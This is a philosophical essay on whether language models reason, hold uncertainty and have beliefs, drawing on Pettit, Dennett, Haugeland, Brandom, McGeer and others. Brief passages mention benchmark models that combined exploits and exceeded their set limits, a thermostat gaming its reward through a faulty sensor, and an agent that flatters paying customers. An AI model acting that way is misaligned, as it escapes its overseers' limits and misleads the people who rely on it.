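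Someone could accept all these results and still object that the models are only imitating people who reason. Their training text is full of people writing "wait, that can't be right", so they write it too. Chacón Sartori connects this objection with the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems that produce plausible text without understanding it. He also borrows Peter Lipton's distinction between a "lovely" explanation, which is elegant and satisfying, and a "likely" one, which is probably true. Training a model to write what people find convincing could make its explanations more satisfying without making them more likely to be true.

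This is a good reason not to judge a chain of thought by how it reads. In one of von Recum's experiments, the researchers had another model reword the reasoning so far while keeping its content. The new version was more confident, with doubt in only about 7% of its sentences, and the original model continued in the same style. It wrote much less in most cases and made more mistakes than after the other changes. This even seems to support the objection, because a mathematician wouldn't normally become careless after someone rewrote her notes in a firmer tone.

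But the result also shows that the doubts affect how well a model does, because a model that wrote "wait" less often did worse. In a set of logic problems, the researchers added the word themselves after each change. This raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points when the change was an unrelated text near the beginning. After a wrong step, it changed accuracy by less than one point, but models usually recovered from those steps without help.

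The best reply to the objection is that written reasoning only has to play a certain causal role to pass the tests. Suppose a model writes that two of its claims conflict, and this leads it to give one of them up. The sentence has played the same role as the woman's realisation outside the museum, wherever the model learned to write such sentences. Several of the models that recovered so well had learned to reason by copying text from another model, DeepSeek-R1. In Pettit's own account, people learn to reason by first answering one another. Imitation is an even less plausible explanation of a proof that nobody had written before. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the AI proof uses a completely new construction.

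By Pettit's standard, the better reasoning models sometimes reason, and at other times they write out steps that don't affect an answer they have already reached. We can't tell which is happening from the text alone, so we have to judge each piece of reasoning separately, not the model in general. Someone could object that real reasoning also takes understanding or responsibility, which no causal role could supply. That may be right, but Pettit's account doesn't require either one.

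### Being uncertain about a question

Pettit's reasoner asks itself questions, and a question isn't something anyone can believe. Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, argues that some uncertainty is an attitude to a question rather than to a proposition. For example, Maria, a young pupil, has learned that there are eight planets but not what they are. When her teacher asks which is the largest, Maria understands the question and is uncertain about the answer, but she has no credence that it is Jupiter, because she has never heard of Jupiter. Her uncertainty needn't be a belief about herself either, since small children and animals can be uncertain without being able to think about what they know.

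If Rosa is right, we can't find this kind of uncertainty by looking for credences. A network could have it by producing an output that stands for a question, but only if the output has the effects that uncertainty should have. A classifier does nothing further with its output. Suppose a network gives rain a probability of 0.85, and the program that uses it treats anything above 0.8 as certain. The whole system then plans for rain and makes no allowance for a dry day. Rosa prefers to say that the system isn't uncertain, rather than that it ignores its uncertainty, because nothing in it has the effects of uncertainty.

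A reasoning model is a better candidate because the questions it writes become part of its input. The doubts that von Recum and colleagues measured behaved much as open questions should, appearing when something went wrong, often leading to a check, and soon fading.

Rosa's preferred view is less convincing when a model expresses doubt in its chain of thought and then answers the user without hedging. If the doubt made the model check its work, the model was uncertain for a time, even though its answer doesn't show it. The checking may have resolved the doubt. If it didn't, we would naturally criticize the model for ignoring its own uncertainty, and Rosa admits that his view rules out this criticism.

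A model can also be in Maria's position. Suppose a user asks which function in a long program is making it crash, and the model hasn't opened any of the files. It can't have a credence about a particular function, because it doesn't yet know what the functions are. If it reads the files, follows up what it finds and names a function only when it has a reason to, the question is guiding its behaviour, as Maria's question would guide hers if she went to look up the planets. If it immediately names a function that sounds likely, it has answered the question without ever being uncertain about it.

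## What else might be needed: links to the world, stakes and answerability

Suppose a model does read the files before it says which function is making a program crash. Someone could grant that it reasoned well and still hold that its beliefs exist only in our description of it. In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) reads Dennett's intentional stance this way. On his reading, someone who says a robotic vacuum cleaner believes its docking station is in the kitchen is only treating it as if it had that belief, to predict where it will go. This reading fits what Dennett wrote in 1971 better than what he wrote ten years later, but many people hold the view, whether or not Dennett did.

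A sceptic of this kind usually thinks the machine lacks something. It may have too little contact with the things its beliefs are supposed to be about, nothing may matter to it, or it may not be possible to hold it to what it says. Engineers could try to supply what is missing in each case.

### The thermostat that knows about Winnipeg

A simple thermostat's states are hardly about heat, since the same mechanism would control the water in a tank if we connected it to one. Dennett imagines improving it bit by bit. He gives it an eye that can tell when the people in the room are huddled and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. He adds some information about geography, so that it can work out it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the draught-proofing.

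These improvements make the thermostat much harder to use for anything else. Suppose we connect it to a water tank, so that the state that used to mean "too cold" now occurs when the tank is too empty. The sight of shivering people would still cause that state, and the state would still lead the thermostat to order heating fuel and check for draughts, none of which makes sense for a tank. Dennett thinks that we eventually reach a device we can't imagine working in any other setting, and that we then say it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

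He borrows a comparison with codebreaking from John McCarthy. In a cipher that swaps each letter for another, XQQ could stand for "add", "egg" or "see", but a long message normally makes sense in only one way. Likewise, the more a system's states are connected to one another and to its surroundings, the fewer ways there are to interpret them all.

The actual surroundings of even a very rich system help determine what its states are about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except for some difference we can't detect, such as the chemistry of what people there call water. If someone swapped you with your double there, you wouldn't notice. But until the swap, your belief that the boiler is on would have been about the boiler in your own cellar, not your double's, because that is the one you had been dealing with. Dennett makes the same point about a simple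 thermostat, whose states are about a particular boiler because it is attached to it.

A plain chatbot has few such links while it is running, which is why Shanahan says it can't look inside a pot. An agent that works on a computer has many more, since it can list the contents of a folder, open a file, run a program and read the error message. If someone moves a file, the agent's next attempt to open it will fail, and it may search for the file elsewhere. McCarthy's comparison suggests that even with a text-only model, we can't interpret its sentences in just any way, because few interpretations could fit so many connected sentences. But such a model can't find out what has changed in the world since its training unless someone tells it.

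Dennett holds that there is "no magic moment" at which an improved thermostat starts to represent the world. The improvements should still persuade a sceptic who thought the machine's beliefs existed only in our description because we could equally well have described it as measuring water. They won't persuade someone who thinks a machine's only workable description might still be just a description.

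### Why 550 is a credit score

Cameras and microphones may not be the links that matter. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. The bank tells her that the number represents her creditworthiness, and she asks what makes it mean that.

The bank shows Lucie the network, which has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. It also shows her the 100,000 numbers that the network received about her and lets her watch the calculation. She points to a unit in the middle whose output is 13,483 and asks what that number means about her credit. The bank can't tell her. Nothing in the arithmetic is labelled as being about credit, and the programmers could have used other examples to train the same starting network to guess people's politics or favourite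 films.

Cappelen and Dever are externalists, which means they think that what a state or a word is about depends on its relations to things outside the system. The best-known version concerns names. We can refer to Shakespeare without having met him because we learned his name from people who learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to him. Cappelen and Dever think existing versions of externalism are too closely tied to human beings, and they try to restate them so that they apply to machines. They start from the thought that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of its causal history. The programmers trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor, and adjusted it until its scores came close to the assessors'.

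If this is right, engineers don't have to add anything, because a network trained on credit records already has the relation that gives its outputs their content. But its training history could support more than one reading of those outputs. That history ties them most directly to the assessors' scores, so 550 might mean only that an assessor would have given Lucie a low score. Assessors who distrusted everyone from her part of town might have done that even if she always pays her debts.

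A sceptic can accept all of this externalist account and still deny that the network has beliefs, because a thing can have content without having beliefs. An assessor's old file card with 550 written on it is about somebody's credit because of its history, but nobody thinks the card believes anything. Externalism explains how a network's numbers can have meaning, but not whether the network uses them as a believer would.

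### Marion Starlight

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer an argument for belief based on a model's relations to things outside it. They first defend the opposite view, that a language model is like a library or a photocopier and only passes on what people have written. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to him because someone wrote the original, even if the page blew into a faulty copier.

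Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think the photocopier view can explain these. The words get their meanings from the training text. The sentences make sense because the training text does, and a model trained on gibberish would have produced gibberish. A program that picked words at random could also produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but only by chance, as wind might blow sand into the shape of the words.

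The view has more trouble with new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the model made it up as instructed, no text in its training data used it for him. They also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. No human writer could have referred to those parts, since they didn't exist until the model drew them.

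Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways in which people might still be the source of the reference:

- People scored the model's answers during training. But models without that training also write text that seems meaningful, and would probably manage the task well enough.
- The model's makers meant its words to refer to things, as the maker of a thermometer means its readings to stand for temperatures. But one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the new name referred to Robespierre only in the first case.
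- The user meant the new name to refer to someone. But a program that generates random prompts might hit on the same request by chance, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- The reader gives the name its reference. Cappelen and Dever hold a view of this kind, on which we should interpret a system in the way that gives us the most knowledge. But suppose a species of frog croaked only before rain, and the croak sounded like the English word "rain". We could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be using a word.

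If the model does have intentions, a standard theory can explain how its new names refer, since on that theory a speaker introduces a name by intending to use it for something. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names are some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least as interpretationists understand them. They add that someone could avoid this conclusion by denying that the new names refer to anything.

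The Robespierre example is weaker than it looks. Suppose a simple program replaces every "Robespierre" in a biography with the same random string of letters. The string plausibly refers to Robespierre because it stands wherever his name stood, though nobody would credit the program with an intention. "Marion Starlight" might get its reference in a similar way, from a name people already used. The picture is a better example, since its parts had no earlier names to replace.

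Against a sceptic, this argument has an advantage over the improved thermostat. If we can say only that a machine behaves as if it had an intention, then presumably we can say only that it behaves as if it had introduced a name. So someone who thinks that the new names really refer, and that reference requires a real intention, can't treat the intention as only a way of describing the model. But it is much less obvious that the names refer than that the model used them consistently, and a sceptic can explain the consistency without mentioning reference.

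### Caring about being right

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that better links to the world would not be enough. He complained that computers "don't give a damn", a remark that *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* traces to a 1979 essay of his. He gave his reasons in a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. On his view, a state can be about something only if it can be right or wrong about it, and whether it is right must depend on the thing itself. A map gets its aboutness from people who care whether it is accurate. Haugeland calls this kind of aboutness derivative. He calls aboutness original when it doesn't come from something else that already has it.

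Haugeland's example of the original kind is science. A theory allows some experimental results and rules out others, so an experiment can conflict with it. A person who didn't mind such conflicts couldn't be a scientist, because she would have no reason to check the equipment, repeat the experiment or change the theory. Haugeland thinks that at least some people must also be ready to give up a whole theory when these steps keep failing to resolve the conflict.

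He was confident that computers could never take this kind of responsibility. He argued that a person can refuse to follow a rule, but a computer has to execute whatever program has the highest priority. He considered the reply that a person who refuses out of conscience is only following a higher-priority rule, and called it "absurd, and even vile", which does little to answer it. His comparison also confuses the whole system with its parts. A language model can refuse a user's instruction while the computer executes the program exactly as written, just as a woman can refuse an order while her neurons follow the laws of chemistry.

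Brian Cantwell Smith developed a similar view in his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains his distinction between reckoning and judgment in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. Reckoning is skill at calculation, which for Smith includes nearly everything that AI does well. Judgment is fair and open-minded thought that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. (Pettit means much less by the word, only making up one's mind.) Smith held that for a system to take something to be an object in the world, there must be a right and a wrong for the system, and "that difference must matter, to it". Mitchell agrees, and thinks today's chatbots have no beliefs because they have no self for which anything is at stake.

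This is too strong as a condition on each belief. A bored clerk can believe that the form in front of her is blank without caring whether she is right. Smith also describes judgment as the standard to which human thinking should aspire, and people who fall short of it, as most of us often do, still have beliefs, including careless and prejudiced ones. His contrast between reckoning and judgment therefore gives us a good reason not to let a machine decide who gets parole, but it doesn't show that the machine has no beliefs about the prisoners.

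Haugeland's argument is harder to dismiss because it is about where standards of correctness come from. The clerk may not care about this form, but she would care if she were wrong about the stairs. If nothing were ever at stake for a system, its mistakes might be mistakes only by our standards, like those of a fuel gauge. A theory can instead base the standard on a history of selection or training, but a standard based on caring would have the advantage of being at work in the system now.

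Engineers might try to give a neural network stakes with a reward, a number that goes up when the system does well. But when developers train a language model, the training program uses the reward to change the weights, and the model itself usually never receives it. After training, there may be no reward at all, though the model keeps the behavior it learned.

We could look for signs that errors matter to the trained model. Suppose it is 80% confident that a certain function is causing a crash. An hour of tests would settle the question, and if the model changed the wrong function, the user would lose ten hours of work. Without the tests, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10, or two hours, which is more than the hour the tests take, so they are worth running. If the user would lose only two hours, the expected loss is 0.4 hours, and the tests aren't worth running. A model that tests in the first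 case and goes ahead without testing in the second is treating a mistake as something to avoid. The models that grew no more careful when mistakes carried severe penalties did badly on a test like this. But a short program could do the same calculation, so passing would not be enough to show that errors matter to the model.

A better test puts the reward in conflict with the truth. Suppose the improved thermostat scores a point for every minute its sensor reads 20°C. The sensor develops a fault and reads three degrees too high, so the thermostat gets full marks while the room is at 17°C. If only the score matters, repairing the sensor gains nothing and could lose points. A person who wanted the room to be warm would throw the faulty sensor away. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, mentions a security incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face reported in July 2026, in which models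 pursuing a narrow goal in a benchmark test combined unforeseen exploits and went beyond the limits set for them. Models can pursue a goal this effectively without aiming at the truth.

Another proposal is that a system must have its own existence to look after. *Toward an Enactive Conception of Productive Practices* (Di Paolo, Lawler and Vaccari, 2023) sets out the enactive account of agency, which requires, among other things, self-individuation. Roughly, the system must keep itself going as something distinct from its surroundings, as a cell does by renewing its membrane. Present AI systems don't do this, since a company pays for the electricity and replaces broken chips. Engineers could come closer by building an agent that had to earn money for its own computing time and stopped running when the money ran out.

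Mistakes would then have consequences for the agent, but only if they lost it money. If customers paid more for flattery than for accurate advice, it would earn more by flattering them. Belief also doesn't seem to depend on wanting to survive. A dying man who no longer wants to live can still know what day it is. The need to survive might explain why evolution produced creatures that care about anything, but it doesn't make a system care about being right.

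A thermostat that repaired its own sensor even though this lowered its score would come closest to what Haugeland wanted, and it should impress a sceptic who agrees with him. If the sceptic replies that it still wouldn't feel anything, the objection is now about consciousness, which the bored clerk has whether or not she cares about her form.

### Keeping one's word

A person who makes a claim also has to answer for it. Brandom, whose parrot says "That's red" without making a claim, describes this in terms of commitments and entitlements. If Ann tells you that the bridge is open, she commits herself to what follows, for example that you can drive across it, and she can't consistently add that it is shut for repairs. She is entitled to the claim if she has a good reason for it, such as having seen cars on the bridge this morning. If it turns out she was looking at an old photograph, she loses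 the entitlement and should take back what she said. You keep track of her commitments and entitlements, and she keeps track of yours, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

Fenoglio argues that when people talk to language models, only the people keep score. The user decides whether an answer is correct, people bear the consequences of acting on it, and the answer counts for something only if somebody takes it up. Fenoglio thinks this would remain true however capable models became, because being answerable is a position in a practice, not an ability. Anyone in that position must be open to challenge and sanctions, and must bear the consequences of losing their entitlement. No behaviour could show that a model occupies this position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it to an artificial system.

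This is a reasonable account of who should pay when a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but it doesn't work as well for belief, because people can be denied standing and still have beliefs. Courts in the American South refused to let enslaved people testify against white people, but those who were barred still had beliefs about what they had seen. Fenoglio could reply, correctly, that enslaved people still held one another to account. But then a believer doesn't need standing with everyone, and we need to know why a model's exchanges with its users don't count. If a model tells a user that she has added up a column wrongly, and she checks it and agrees, the model seems to have assessed her claim. Fenoglio would say that the correction counts only because she accepted it, but a human colleague's correction also has no effect on the accounts until someone accepts it.

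The philosopher Victoria McGeer connects answerability with belief more directly. She thinks that talking about beliefs helps to shape them, while many philosophers treat it only as a way of finding out about states that people already have. Suppose a manager says he trusts his new accountant, then notices that he is secretly checking all her figures. He can stop checking, or he can admit that he doesn't trust her. If he does neither, his colleagues may well point out the inconsistency. On McGeer's view, we can usually speak with authority about our own beliefs partly because we make ourselves live up to what we say about them.

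Leo Townsend argues that telling others what we believe makes us accountable to them, and that we can use this accountability to hold on to a belief when we expect to be tempted to drop it. For example, a patient convinced that her treatment works might tell her sister so, knowing that her sister will remind her if an advertisement for a miracle cure tempts her.

To build something similar, engineers would need to give an agent a lasting record of what it has told people and make it consult that record before acting. If its plans conflicted with the record, it would have to change the plans or take back what it had said. Some agents already keep files of observations and plans from one day to the next. Fenoglio regards such memory as an advance in automating work and sees no reason to think it makes a system accountable.

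A lasting record of its claims isn't enough to make a program reliable, because it could go on repeating them whatever happened. Suppose an agent tells a user on Monday that it has backed up her files. On Wednesday, while doing something else, it finds a log showing that the backup failed. Without a lasting record, the agent has no way of knowing that anyone is relying on what it said. An agent that had the record and kept its word would tell her without being asked, because she might delete the originals.

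Answerability would help with two weaknesses of present models. Their opinions can change from one run to the next without new evidence, which made some of them look more like Williams's propositional moods than beliefs. An agent that had to explain such changes to the people it had spoken to would have a reason to make up its mind. Models also act more boldly than their stated confidence supports, as in Aggarwal's experiment. An agent that regulated itself in McGeer's way would notice that it had stated 55% confidence and was about to act as if it had stated 95%. Its reports about its beliefs would then predict its actions better.

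None of this is necessary for having a belief, since a dog that has never told anyone anything can believe that the cat is up a tree. But it could change the sceptic's position in an interesting way. If a user tells such an agent "you believe the backup failed", and the agent accepts this and acts accordingly, her description has helped to bring about the state it describes. That is difficult to square with the view that the belief exists only in the description. (People may still have to pay for the agent's mistakes. Parents pay for a window that their child breaks, though the child may have sincerely believed that the ball would miss.)

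### Whether an addition can be more than a richer pattern

A determined sceptic can object to every addition in the same way, saying that a camera only supplies more numbers, a reward is one more number, and a memory is a file. Whatever engineers build, somebody will be able to explain how it works without mentioning belief. Under Fenoglio's criterion, this objection is always available, because no change to the machine alone could be enough for belief.

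But we can explain people in this way too, so the reply can't rule out belief by itself. A sceptic has to name something that people have and the machine lacks, and engineers can then try to build it. A sceptic who says that nothing engineers could build would ever count has to defend a different objection.

The sceptic is right, though, that adding links to the world, stakes or answerability may only give us more behaviour to describe. Dennett separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that descriptions in terms of belief pick out a real pattern in what people do. The second is that a roughly matching pattern inside the brain produces the pattern in behaviour. He thinks the evidence for the first claim is overwhelming, and that there are good but not conclusive reasons to accept the second. An addition would give us more than behaviour to describe if it provided evidence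 that a roughly matching pattern inside the machine produces the pattern in its behaviour.

Engineers could build the improved thermostat in two ways. They could connect each sensor to each response separately, with one circuit that turns on the boiler when people shiver, another that orders fuel in December, and so on. Or they could combine all the evidence into a single estimate of the room's temperature, which then guides everything the thermostat does. The two versions might behave alike for years. But if an engineer raised the second version's estimate from 15°C to 22°C, it would turn off the boiler, cancel the fuel order and tell the people in the room that they should be warm. To get all these effects in the first version, the engineer would have to change several circuits.

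Now suppose someone has been holding a candle under the sensor. The second version detects people shivering, stops relying on the sensor and lowers its estimate, even though it loses points by doing so. It also tells the people that it was wrong an hour ago when it said the room was warm. All of this is still circuitry, but an engineer could find the estimate, change it and watch the rest of the behaviour change with it. The belief that the room is cold would therefore no longer be only an observer's way of summing up what the thermostat does.
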